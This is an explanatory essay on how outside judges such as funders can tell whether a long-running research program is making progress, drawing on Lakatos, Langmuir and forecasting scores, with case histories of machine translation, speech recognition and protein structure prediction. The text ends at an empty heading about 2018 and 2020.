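# Judging from the outside whether a technical research program is making real progress

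## What an outside judge has to go on

A research program is a sustained effort by many people toward one technical goal, based on shared assumptions about how the problem works. Examples include the search for a drug against a particular disease and the attempt to get energy from nuclear fusion. Such programs often run for decades, and long before they succeed or fail, people outside them have to decide whether to fund them, plan around them or believe what their members promise. An outside judge is anyone who must assess a program without having worked in it, such as a funder, a reviewer from another field or a member of the public. Outside judges now face this problem with AI alignment research too, the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

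An outside judge can easily see that papers are accumulating, budgets are rising, and the researchers sound sure of themselves, but this is true of programs that later fail as well as those that succeed. *Pathological Science* (1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk by the chemist Irving Langmuir, describes several physical effects that attracted serious scientists and turned out not to exist. Langmuir said that such effects usually drew hundreds of papers, and that some lasted fifteen or twenty years before they faded. Researchers working on one of them, the Allison effect, announced five or six new chemical elements. Confidence is no better a guide. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), observed that people have been totally committed to absurd beliefs, while scientists are often skeptical of even their best theories.

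An outside judge needs better indicators than activity. An indicator is something the judge can observe before anyone knows the outcome and that changes how likely success looks. It has to be more common in programs that succeed than in programs that fail, or the reverse, and activity mostly isn't.

### Three ways to stall

One problem to look for is a mistake in the program's basic understanding, the assumptions about causes and mechanisms that must be true for its method to work. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new radiation, N-rays, that he said made dimly lit objects easier to see. N-rays did not exist, so better instruments could only have exposed the mistake sooner.

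In other programs the understanding is right, or close to it, but the tools are missing. In the early nineteenth century William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of pure chemical elements are whole numbers. Careful measurements kept contradicting him; chlorine, for instance, came out near 35.5. Chemists could purify their samples only by chemical means, which do not separate isotopes, the lighter and heavier varieties of one element. Each isotope of chlorine does weigh close to a whole number. Lakatos, in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), treated this as a program that others eventually carried through. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend explained that such delays occur because testing a theory depends on other sciences, which may lag behind. Testing Copernican astronomy, for example, required assumptions about the atmosphere, about motion and about how telescopes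 and eyes work, and nobody could expect all of these to improve as soon as Copernicus needed them.

A program can also stall because nobody defined the goal well. Suppose researchers set out to make schools "better." One group raises test scores, another lowers the dropout rate, and they cannot tell which has made more progress. Researchers then usually settle on a proxy, something they measure because they cannot yet measure the real goal. The proxy may improve for years without bringing the goal any closer.

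A program whose basic understanding is wrong and one that lacks tools look much the same from outside, because both produce results slowly and ask for more time. A funder should stop funding the first, but might wait for the second or pay for its tools. The members' own diagnosis is unreliable, since people with a wrong theory often sincerely blame the equipment.

### Predictions made in advance

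Lakatos made the best-known proposal for telling a healthy program from a failing one. He argued that every program has a "hard core" of assumptions that its members defend stubbornly, surrounded by a "protective belt" of further hypotheses that they adjust when observations conflict with predictions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and checks his assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or supposes that an unknown planet is pulling on the visible one.

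An outside judge learns little from counting failures. When Newton published his theory, it could not properly explain even the moon's motion, and a distinguished physicist's experiment contradicted Einstein's relativity the year it appeared. For Lakatos, a program is progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of these come true. Using Newton's theory, Edmond Halley calculated from a short stretch of a comet's path that the comet would return, and it did, after both men had died. In a degenerating program, the members only make room for facts they already know. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society. It happened in Russia, and Marxists came up with an explanation afterwards.

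Bold predictions alone don't show that a research program is making progress. A theory of radiation that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924 made new predictions, and all of them failed.

A dated prediction helps an outside judge, who usually can't inspect a theory's logic, because it rules out the possibility that people shaped the theory to fit an answer they already knew. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes thought the order of discovery should not matter, since the support that evidence gives a theory ought to depend only on the theory and the evidence. This is hard to dispute as a point of logic, but it doesn't help a judge who can't check the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes a refinement that Lakatos later accepted from his colleague Elie Zahar. Under it, a fact already known can count as new if nobody designed the program's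 core to explain it. For example, explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit counted for Einstein, even though astronomers had known about it for decades, because he had built his theory to solve other problems. The refinement seems right, but it also requires an outsider to find out what the theorist was trying to do.

The harder problem is deciding how long to give a program. Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young programs, which may need decades before they predict anything, and he allowed that a program far behind its rival may still recover. Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that such standards have practical force only with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. Without a limit, nobody can say that staying with a failing program is plainly irrational, but members can challenge any limit by asking why they should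 not wait a little longer if waiting was acceptable so far.

Lakatos answered that Feyerabend had confused judging a program with advising its members. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating program, as long as he does not deny its poor public record: "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk." Lakatos added that this gives less freedom than it seems to, because journal editors should refuse the program's papers and research foundations should refuse to fund it. He conceded that such decisions take common sense and may be controversial.

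This answer is incomplete, because if foundations follow the advice, they will defund some programs that were about to recover, which is the mistake Lakatos wanted to avoid. If they ignore it, his verdicts have no consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos never worked out a fuller reply, and the problem remains open.

The dilemma is milder for a funder than for a philosopher. A funder only has to show that the money would do more elsewhere, not that the program is beyond rescue, and Lakatos's method is designed for comparing rivals. The method offers much less when a program has no rival. In that case, the funder can at least ask the members what they expect to find and by when, and record the answer, so that both sides agree on the missing time limit. Failing to meet it would not prove the program hopeless, but the members would have to acknowledge the missed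 deadline when asking for more time.

### Signs in the experiments themselves

Lakatos's test needs years of history, but Langmuir's visit to a laboratory at Columbia University took a day. In 1929 the physicist Bergen Davis told staff at General Electric's research laboratory, where Langmuir worked, about experiments he had done with a colleague named Barnes. They sent a beam of alpha particles (helium atoms stripped of their electrons) alongside a stream of electrons. At certain voltages, they said, about 80% of the particles captured an electron, and a change of a hundredth of a volt made the effect vanish. Barnes measured this by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room.

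The laboratory's director was impressed and suggested giving Davis and Barnes counting equipment worth perhaps several thousand dollars. Langmuir wanted to look first. At Columbia he asked the assistant who controlled the voltage to change it without telling Barnes. This failed at first, because the assistant leaned back in his chair whenever the voltage was off, and Barnes could see him. So Langmuir had him switch between two voltages and adjust both with equal care. Barnes's counts then had nothing to do with the voltage. Barnes at once suggested that there was gas in the tube. Davis could not believe the result and presented the work to the National Academy of Sciences anyway. About a year and a half later, a short note in a physics journal reported that the effect could not be reproduced.

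From this and similar cases Langmuir drew six symptoms of what he called pathological science:

1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and a stronger cause does not produce a larger one.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of what anyone can detect, or takes very many measurements to show.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that conflict with experience.
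5. They meet criticism with excuses thought up on the spot.
6. The share of supporters rises to about half and then falls slowly toward nothing.

An outsider can use some of Langmuir's symptoms. It takes no special training to ask what happens when the cause gets stronger. With N-rays, ten bricks that supposedly stored the rays had no more effect than one. The last symptom, support that rises and then falls, is of little use during the rise, because a program that will later lose support looks the same as one that won't. The fifth, meeting criticism with ad hoc excuses, can also appear in sound programs. Newtonians answered criticism with rescue hypotheses, and one of these, an unknown planet, led to the discovery of Neptune. An excuse is worrying when it leads to no new test. Langmuir also built his list from cases he already believed to be false, and did not check how many sound programs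 show the same symptoms. A match with the list can therefore be a reason for suspicion, but an outsider can't tell from it how strong the suspicion should be.

Langmuir's visit may be more useful than his list. He ran a blind test, in which the people being tested must commit to their answers before they learn the correct ones, and he needed little knowledge of the theory to do it. But a single blind test can mislead. By Langmuir's account, the American Chemical Society had already decided to publish nothing more on the Allison effect when Allison correctly identified twenty or thirty secretly labeled solutions. The society published that result, and nothing came of it. The chemist Wendell Latimer also got Allison's method to work and used it to report a rare form of hydrogen, but he could never repeat the experiment afterwards. A successful test therefore needs to be repeated, preferably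 by people with no stake in the answer.

### Whether research can fix the problem at all

Some programs face harder problems than others, however well their members work. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz and the economist Richard Nelson offered three rules for spotting the problems that research and development can fix. They compared vaccination, where research has brought steady progress, with teaching children to read, where it has not. *Three rules for technological fixes*, Hill's blog post about the essay, lists the rules.

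The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship that connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine contains most of what makes it effective, so it works even where a health system is badly run, while a reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school. People must also be able to assess the technology's effects by relatively unambiguous criteria. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, explains that the effectiveness of vaccines is hard to dispute, which let doctors, insurers and regulators work toward the same end even though vaccines have always had opponents. For reading, there is no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Finally, research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. Vaccination had such a core more than two hundred years ago, developed from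 trial and folk wisdom without basic research.

Sarewitz told ASU News that when a problem does not meet the rules, a program should present itself as a search for fundamental knowledge with a significant chance of failure, and should not advertise success in the short or medium term. This is a claim about how quickly such a program can succeed and how honestly it should describe its prospects, not a prediction that it will fail.

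Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory and no standard core to improve, and his first results came partly by chance. The paper recommends using the rules to screen out unpromising routes before looking closely at the rest. Even in screening, the rule about a technical core counts against every program that is trying to build the first one, even though that work is necessary.

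### Which experts to believe

Most outside judges listen to experts rather than run blind tests or read the papers, and experts disagree. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice who cannot evaluate the subject matter might have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considered five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

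Arguments are of limited help to a novice because he cannot check their technical premises. He can notice when one expert answers every objection and another leaves some unanswered, but a fluent speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

Counting heads is also risky, and Goldman used probability theory to show why. Suppose expert X accepts a claim H, and then expert Y accepts it too. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

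$$P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

When one expert, Y, agrees with another, X, the agreement is extra evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. If Y would agree 80% of the time in either case, a novice who has heard X learns nothing from Y, and a thousand people like Y would add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it does not hold in general, though he agrees that siding with the larger group of experts is often a bad idea. Members of a research program learned from the same teachers and share the same basic understanding, so if that understanding is wrong, they will tend to be wrong together. The agreement of an expert from a neighboring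 field who has checked the reasoning may be stronger evidence than the agreement of ten more members.

Credentials have a similar weakness, since they show only that established members of a field were satisfied with a newcomer. An expert's interests are easier to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to detect. Goldman's example is researchers who habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders because their funding depends on it.

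Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get. Anyone may later be able to answer a question that only experts can answer today. Few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice who sees someone get such questions right repeatedly can infer that the person has real expertise without sharing it. A research program's main question may stay open for decades, however, so a judge who wants a track record has to build it from smaller predictions along the way, or from the forecaster's record on other programs.

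### Scoring a forecast

Experts who give probabilities make such records easier to keep. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. The base rate is how often comparable efforts have succeeded in the past, and deciding which efforts are comparable is often the hardest part. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For $N$ forecasts it is

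$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

where $f_i$ is the stated probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

Anna and Ben each forecast the same 100 research programs, of which 20 will succeed. Anna knows only the base rate, so she gives every program a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help a funder choose among the programs. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. Ben gives 20 of the programs a 60% chance, and 12 of those succeed. He gives the other 80 a 10% chance, and 8 of those succeed. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts help the funder choose, and his score is 0.12. If Ben had been overconfident and given his 20 favorites a 90% chance, his calibration would be poor and his score would rise to 0.138, which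 is still better than Anna's.

Neither good calibration nor a low Brier score shows by itself that a forecaster knows anything about the programs in question. If only 2 programs in 100 succeed, someone who says 2% every time scores about 0.02 without looking at any of them. It is more useful to compare a forecaster's score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, over enough forecasts that luck averages out. Collecting enough forecasts is hard because so few research programs reach a clear outcome within a forecaster's career.

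## Machine translation and speech recognition

Computers now translate text and transcribe speech well enough for everyday use. Research on both began around 1950, and by the end of the 1960s both had a reputation for promising more than they delivered. John Pierce, an engineer and executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories, did much to create that reputation. He chaired the committee that judged machine translation in 1966, and attacked speech recognition in a 1969 letter. US government funding for both later stopped. It returned in the 1980s, after a defense research manager found a way to measure progress.

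### A demonstration with 250 words

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian fed Russian sentences into a computer, which printed them in English. IBM had built the system with linguists at Georgetown University. The next day, on the front page of the New York Times, Plumb (1954) reported in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that the system had a vocabulary of only 250 words but that there were "no foreseeable limits" to how many it could store. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating several languages in important subject areas in "five, perhaps three, years". He also guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

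Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reconstructs how the demonstration's six rules worked. The dictionary held 250 stems, endings and whole words, each with one or two English equivalents and number codes. The rules used the codes to choose between equivalents or to swap two words. For example, the stem *ugl-* can begin the Russian word for "coal" or the word for "angle." Its code made the program check the ending. The ending *-a* carried the code for the second meaning, so the program translated *ugla* as "angle."

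Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin picked the sentences themselves, and the dictionary contained only the words those sentences needed. Most were short statements about chemistry, such as how starch is made from potatoes. None contained questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Garvin wrote codes to fit the few sentences on general topics. The program could translate the verb *yavlyayetsya* as "appears" or "constitutes," depending on a code attached to the word before it. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears," because in the demonstration Vladimir appears for work late in the morning. Russians also use this verb in sentences such as "Vladimir is the director," where the program would still have chosen "appears."

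The program did apply its rules, so the demonstration wasn't fraudulent. With a bigger dictionary, it could have translated many more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But nobody watching could tell how it would do on a sentence its designers hadn't seen, which was all that mattered for the forecast.

The forecast relied on the assumption that hand-written linguistic rules would scale up, so that a larger system would mostly need more of the same work. But each new word brings new meanings, and the right one often depends on words further away in the sentence or on the subject of the text. A rule that fixes one sentence can also spoil another. The demonstration won the Georgetown researchers about $400,000 from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million more, but they quickly discovered these problems. They studied the 1954 codes for a few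 months and then abandoned them, and by early 1957 Georgetown had four groups trying four different methods. An outside judge would have learned more at that point by asking how much of the 1954 system was still in use than from the demonstration.

Bringing their own texts to demonstrations would also have helped outsiders judge machine translation. In 1961 a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had recently left Georgetown, showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* at a conference in Teddington, England. When people in the audience asked to try other Russian texts, the demonstrators refused.

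### What ALPAC measured

The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had paid for machine translation research, and in 1964 they got the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, is usually called the ALPAC report. The committee thought the government could justify the spending either as good science or as a way to get better or cheaper translations soon. The agencies had spent most of the money for the practical reason, so the committee judged the work mainly on that.

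John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, compared the quality of human and machine translations. He took three of each, all of passages from a Russian book, and drew 144 sentences at random. Eighteen students who knew no Russian rated how intelligible each sentence was, from 1 to 9, without knowing whether a person or a machine had translated it. No student saw two versions of the same sentence. After each rating, the student read a careful translation of the original and rated how much it added, which showed how much meaning the first version had lost.

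The human translations averaged between 7.36 and 8.30 for intelligibility, and the machine translations between 4.73 and 5.72. A 5 meant readers could get the general idea only after considerable study. The machine translations also lost more of the meaning and took about twice as long to read.

The Air Force's machine translation was also slower than using outside contractors. Human editors corrected the machine output, and the average document took 109 days. Contractors took 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words, or about 75 days for a typical document of 8,000 words. Much of the Air Force's delay came from editing, production and waiting between steps, so a faster computer would have saved little time.

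ALPAC also estimated what an agency would pay to translate 11 million Russian words, about a year's work:

| Method | Quality, in ALPAC's judgment | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine output corrected by editors | Fair | $400,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Government's pool of part-time translators | Fair | $240,000 |
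| Uncorrected machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |

Uncorrected output looks like a bargain here, but slow reading also costs money. The committee calculated the saving $S$ per thousand words as

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

where $C_H$ and $C_M$ are the costs of human and machine translation, $W$ is a reader's hourly cost, $N$ is the number of readers, and $T_M$ and $T_H$ are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. Human translation cost $21.60 and machine output $7.63, a difference of $13.97. A reader cost $10 an hour and needed an extra 0.08 hours, or 80 cents' worth. The saving is therefore gone by the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of a translation, and at that number the machine would lose about $126 per thousand words. This assumes that somebody read every copy, which is doubtful, since the same committee worried about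 translations that nobody read.

ALPAC asked whether anyone needed more translation, and found that translators were short of work. The government had 4,000 part-time translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The committee found no intelligence organization that wanted more money for human translation.

The 1966 ALPAC report concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation." The government had spent about $20 million on the subject in ten years, more than it spent on all translation in a year. People inside the field weren't much more hopeful about the near term. Garvin, who had written the rules for the 1954 demonstration and now worked at Bunker-Ramo, told the committee that he would not advise the company to open a machine translation service. Victor Yngve of MIT was convinced that fully automatic translation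 would come one day, but said that it needed basic knowledge nobody had yet, and that it was "anybody's guess" when they would get it. An outside judge can often learn more by asking insiders what they would do with their own company's money than by asking whether they believe in the goal.

ALPAC compared samples of recent output with sentences from the 1954 demonstration and pointed out that the old ones read better. In a sample from Georgetown's own later system, guinea pigs had become "the maritime piglets." Hutchins objects that the committee treated a showcase as a fair standard. He is right that the comparison doesn't show the systems getting worse, since the later ones had to handle ordinary scientific text. But it does show that the original demonstration gave little indication of how well a system would translate such text.

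The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, along with practical aids for human translators. Some people feared that readers would take the report as a reason to cut everything, so Pierce added a separate recommendation of $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. The fear was reasonable, although the decline seems to have started earlier. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science* the year after the report, found only a few American institutions with machine translation projects. Hutchins (1996) thinks the report's impact has been somewhat exaggerated, because some projects continued, notably at Wayne State University.

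### Pierce's letter

Pierce's letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" appeared in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in 1969. Slides from IEEE (2021) reproduce its abstract, which begins: "Speech recognition has glamor. Funds have been available. Results have been less glamorous."

This time Pierce had no experiment like Carroll's. He noted that existing systems got about 95% of words right, but only with small vocabularies and few speakers, and he saw no economic use for that. His main argument, as Furui (2015) summarizes it in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, was that listeners constantly guess at what they didn't quite hear, which is why a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that general speech recognition would require a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained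 that the researchers built elaborate systems that did badly for obscure reasons, so their work didn't serve as an experiment and taught them very little.

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its research on speech recognition for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. The letter's effect on government funding is less clear. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a speech program in the first half of the 1970s, after the letter appeared. Only after that program was there almost no federal money for speech recognition or machine translation, for about ten years.

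An outside judge can check Pierce's complaint about experiments without knowing any acoustics, which makes it the most useful part of the letter for that purpose. If a system fails and its builders can't say what they learned, the next system is unlikely to be much better.

### The common task method

Pierce had made people suspicious of this research, and anyone who wanted to fund it again had to deal with that suspicion. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, did so in the mid-1980s by building his program around evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

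The approach is now called the common task method. Every team develops its system using the same recordings and correct transcripts. The organizers keep a separate set of recordings hidden. On the test date, the teams receive these without transcripts, run their systems and hand in the results. A computer program scores all the results in the same way, and the teams then meet to compare them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a neutral government body, ran the evaluation for DARPA. Documents kept by the Linguistic Data Consortium describe a first test in March 1987 and four more by October 1989.

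The usual score is the word error rate. The scoring program lines up the system's output with the correct transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong (substitutions, $S$), left out (deletions, $D$) and added (insertions, $I$). It then divides by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says these ten words, "the price of wheat fell again late on Monday morning," and the system prints "the price of the meat fell again on Monday morning." It replaced "wheat" with "meat," added a "the" and dropped "late." That makes three errors in ten words, or a word error rate of 30%. The score counts all three errors equally, although a grain trader would mind the first much more than the others.

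A test like this would have exposed the weakness of the Georgetown system in an afternoon, because nobody can write rules to fit sentences they haven't seen. Regular testing also changed how researchers worked. Some at first disliked being tested twice a year and compared it to being back in first grade. But automatic scoring takes almost no time or money, and before long they were testing their own systems every hour.

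DARPA made its speech recognition tasks harder over time. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark*, a NIST chart that starts in 1988, covers read speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, newspaper text with 5,000 and then 20,000 words, spontaneous speech, news broadcasts and telephone conversations. Error rates should be compared only within one task, since switching to a harder task can raise them even while the technology is improving. On recorded telephone conversations, the machine error rate was still around 40% in the mid-1990s. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported about 6%, roughly what professional transcribers achieved on the same recordings. Systems typically made more errors in everyday use than in tests, two to four times as many by one rule of thumb.

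### How statistics beat rules

The systems that won these comparisons were mostly statistical. A group at IBM around Frederick Jelinek had worked out the approach in the 1970s. As the online history KubeDojo's *The Statistical Underground* explains, they did not try to write down what speakers might mean, and asked instead which sequence of words was most likely to have produced the sound. In symbols, the system looks for the word sequence $W$ that maximizes

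$$P(A \mid W) \times P(W)$$

where $A$ is the recorded sound. The first factor is how likely those words are to produce that sound, which the system estimates from transcribed recordings. The second is how likely anyone is to say those words at all, which it estimates by counting in large amounts of text.

For instance, a noisy recording might fit "the price of weight" a little better than "the price of wheat," with probabilities in the ratio 6 to 4. If "the price of wheat" is 20 times as common in text, the system multiplies 4 by 20, compares the resulting 80 with 6, and prints "wheat," without needing a hand-written rule about the word.

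This is more or less the guessing that Pierce described. He was right that listeners depend on what they already know about the language, but wrong to think that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence to do something similar. Word counts were good enough for much of it. Around 1990 the IBM group applied the same idea to translation, estimating the probabilities from the English and French versions of the Canadian parliament's proceedings.

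### Whether the verdicts cost the field time

ALPAC was right about the method it examined. Hand-written rules did not lead to good general translation even within a few decades. Critics say the report nevertheless delayed the field by making the whole subject look disreputable, so that funders stayed away from better methods as well.

There is something to this, since the IBM group was already developing a better method when there was little government support. But the method also needed things that hardly existed yet. The review *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* lists what researchers did not know how to do in 1976. The list includes statistical modeling, as well as training data and computing resources, which later grew by several orders of magnitude. The program had stalled because its basic understanding was wrong and because it lacked the tools it needed, and more money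 in 1966 would have fixed at most one of these problems. The money might have let researchers start collecting data earlier, but it might also have funded ten more years of work on rules.

ALPAC's weakest argument was probably the one about demand. The committee counted the translations people requested at 1960s prices and found that human translators could supply them. It dismissed the much larger demand for free translations because it considered people's appetite for anything free insatiable. But a successful program would have made translation very cheap, and people now routinely use machine translation for web pages and messages that they would never have paid a person to translate. When a technology could cut the price of something a hundredfold, demand at the current price is a poor guide to how much people will use it.

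### What a shared score leaves out

Shared tests also have critics. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews, archives and computational analysis to trace the history of AI research. They argue that the field made its most dramatic progress after it stopped judging itself by peer review and theoretical debate and accepted outsiders' goals and narrow numerical tests, an approach they call benchmarking. The tests let researchers set aside old quarrels about how the mind works and made it easy for newcomers with statistical training to prove themselves.

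It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests, because data and computing power grew over the same years and there was no speech recognition field without the tests to compare against. Still, the tests gave funders a measure they had lacked in the 1950s and 1960s, a number that fell when the systems improved and that researchers couldn't easily explain away. Protein researchers later set up a similar contest, called CASP.

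Koch and Peterson also argue that rewarding accuracy on a fixed test gives researchers little reason to care whether anyone can explain a system's answers or how much energy it uses, and that AI research ended up as an "epistemic monoculture," with nearly everyone building larger versions of the same kind of model. Other critics objected that the speech and language tests ignored the people who would use the systems. A new approach usually starts behind one that thousands of people have been refining for years, so a funder who pays only for the best score may never find out whether the new one could have caught up.

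## Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and most of these chains fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein, is slow and often fails. Since the sequence determines the shape, researchers should be able to calculate the shape from the sequence. They tried for about fifty years, and in 2020 a program called AlphaFold2 succeeded for most single proteins.

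In the early 1990s many people thought the problem was nearly solved. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that new methods seemed to be advancing quickly but did much worse in real use. Some researchers may have been "predicting" shapes they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up a contest to test the methods, called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), which has taken place every two years since.

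### A contest with hidden answers

CASP's organizers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have solved but not published, or are about to solve. The organizers release only the sequences. Teams usually get three weeks to send in predicted shapes, and automatic prediction servers get 72 hours. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental shapes, without knowing which team made which prediction. The DARPA speech tests hid the answers in much the same way, but in CASP some shapes are still unsolved when the teams start work.

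In the first round, predictions were essentially random for proteins unlike any with a known shape. The only reliable method was to find a related protein whose shape experimenters had already solved and use it as a template. Even then, teams struggled to get closer to the right answer than the template already was, and calculations based on physics tended to make the errors worse. After the second round, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0," although one assessor said that failure was no longer certain.

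Since the third round, in 1998, CASP has had a score that lets people compare one round with another. Its full name is the global distance test total score, or GDT_TS, and people often shorten it to GDT. A program lays the predicted shape over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid is from its correct position, using one carbon atom in each as the marker. It then works out what percentage of them lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter) and averages the four percentages:

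$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Suppose a tiny protein has ten amino acids, and a prediction misplaces them by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.5, 3.1, 5.0, 7.2 and 30 ångströms. Three are within 1 ångström, five within 2, seven within 4 and nine within 8, so the GDT is (30 + 50 + 70 + 90) / 4 = 60. If the last amino acid were off by 9 ångströms instead of 30, the average error would fall from 5.3 ångströms to 3.2, but the GDT would stay the same. GDT therefore gives credit to a prediction that is mostly right but has one loose end in the wrong place.

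Roughly, a score of 20 is no better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means the local structure is accurate too. Above 80, the details start to be correct. Nobody expects a score of 100, because experiments also contain errors, and CASP's organizers treat anything above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

### The plateau

Scores rose between 1998 and 2002, mostly for proteins of medium difficulty, because better search programs could find more distant relatives to use as templates. The best scores then changed little until 2016. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed in 2018, described ten of these years as "almost absolute stagnation" in his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). Some people in the field wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem.

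A funder reviewing the field in 2010 would have had good reason to be discouraged. The main score had been flat for eight years, and researchers didn't agree on what was missing. Many thought the answer was to simulate the forces between atoms more accurately. Such methods had some impressive successes with small proteins but didn't scale up to large ones. The field could have been lacking tools or relying on a mistaken basic understanding, and no one could tell which from the scores.

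The funder would also have found some reasons for patience. CASP made it hard for researchers to fool themselves, so their scores were real. In every round since 1994, a protein's evolutionary relatives had been a useful source of information, and the supply of their sequences was growing exponentially as sequencing got cheaper. But data and papers also pile up in programs that fail. In 2010 it would have been reasonable to keep funding the databases, which other biologists needed anyway, and to expect little from the predictions for some years.

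### What was building up underneath

Researchers had suspected since the 1990s that protein sequences contained more information than anyone was extracting. Related proteins in different species have similar shapes but somewhat different sequences. If the amino acid at position 80 is smaller whenever the one at position 12 is bigger, the two are probably pressed together in the folded protein, where one has to make room for the other. With enough pairs like this, a program can work out much of the shape.

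Two positions in a protein can be correlated without touching. If position 12 touches position 80, and position 80 touches position 140, then 12 and 140 will also tend to change together, even though they may be far apart. Early methods analyzed one pair at a time, so they couldn't distinguish direct contacts from indirect ones. From around 2010, several academic groups largely solved this problem with statistical models that analyzed all the pairs at once. These models needed at least several hundred related sequences for each protein, so they couldn't have worked well before the sequence databases had grown.

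CASP scored contact prediction separately. Assessors took the contacts that a team was most confident about, between positions far apart on the chain, and calculated what percentage were real. CASP's organizers Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2019) that this figure stayed at or just above 20% for many years. It rose slightly in 2014, then reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. The 2016 rise came mainly from the new statistics. The 2018 rise came from deep learning, in which researchers train large neural networks on examples. The networks treated the table of contacts as an image and learned what such images look like in proteins with known shapes.

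Outsiders therefore had some warning before the main score jumped, but not much. In 2010 a funder who looked up contact precision would have found that it was flat too, and would have had to read the technical papers to learn that a better method was coming. By 2016 the organizers had publicly reported one of the largest single improvements in CASP's history. AlQuraishi calculated that predictions for new kinds of shape also improved about as much between 2014 and 2016 as they did with DeepMind's celebrated entry two years later, but few newspapers covered the earlier improvement.

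The other ingredient was the public archive of protein shapes that experimenters had determined over decades, at a cost of billions of dollars. The review *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts the training set of the first AlphaFold at roughly 29,000 proteins. Predictions still depend heavily on stored data. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026), general-purpose AI coding agents predicted protein shapes reasonably well when they could use databases of sequences and shapes, and much worse when they couldn't.

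### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

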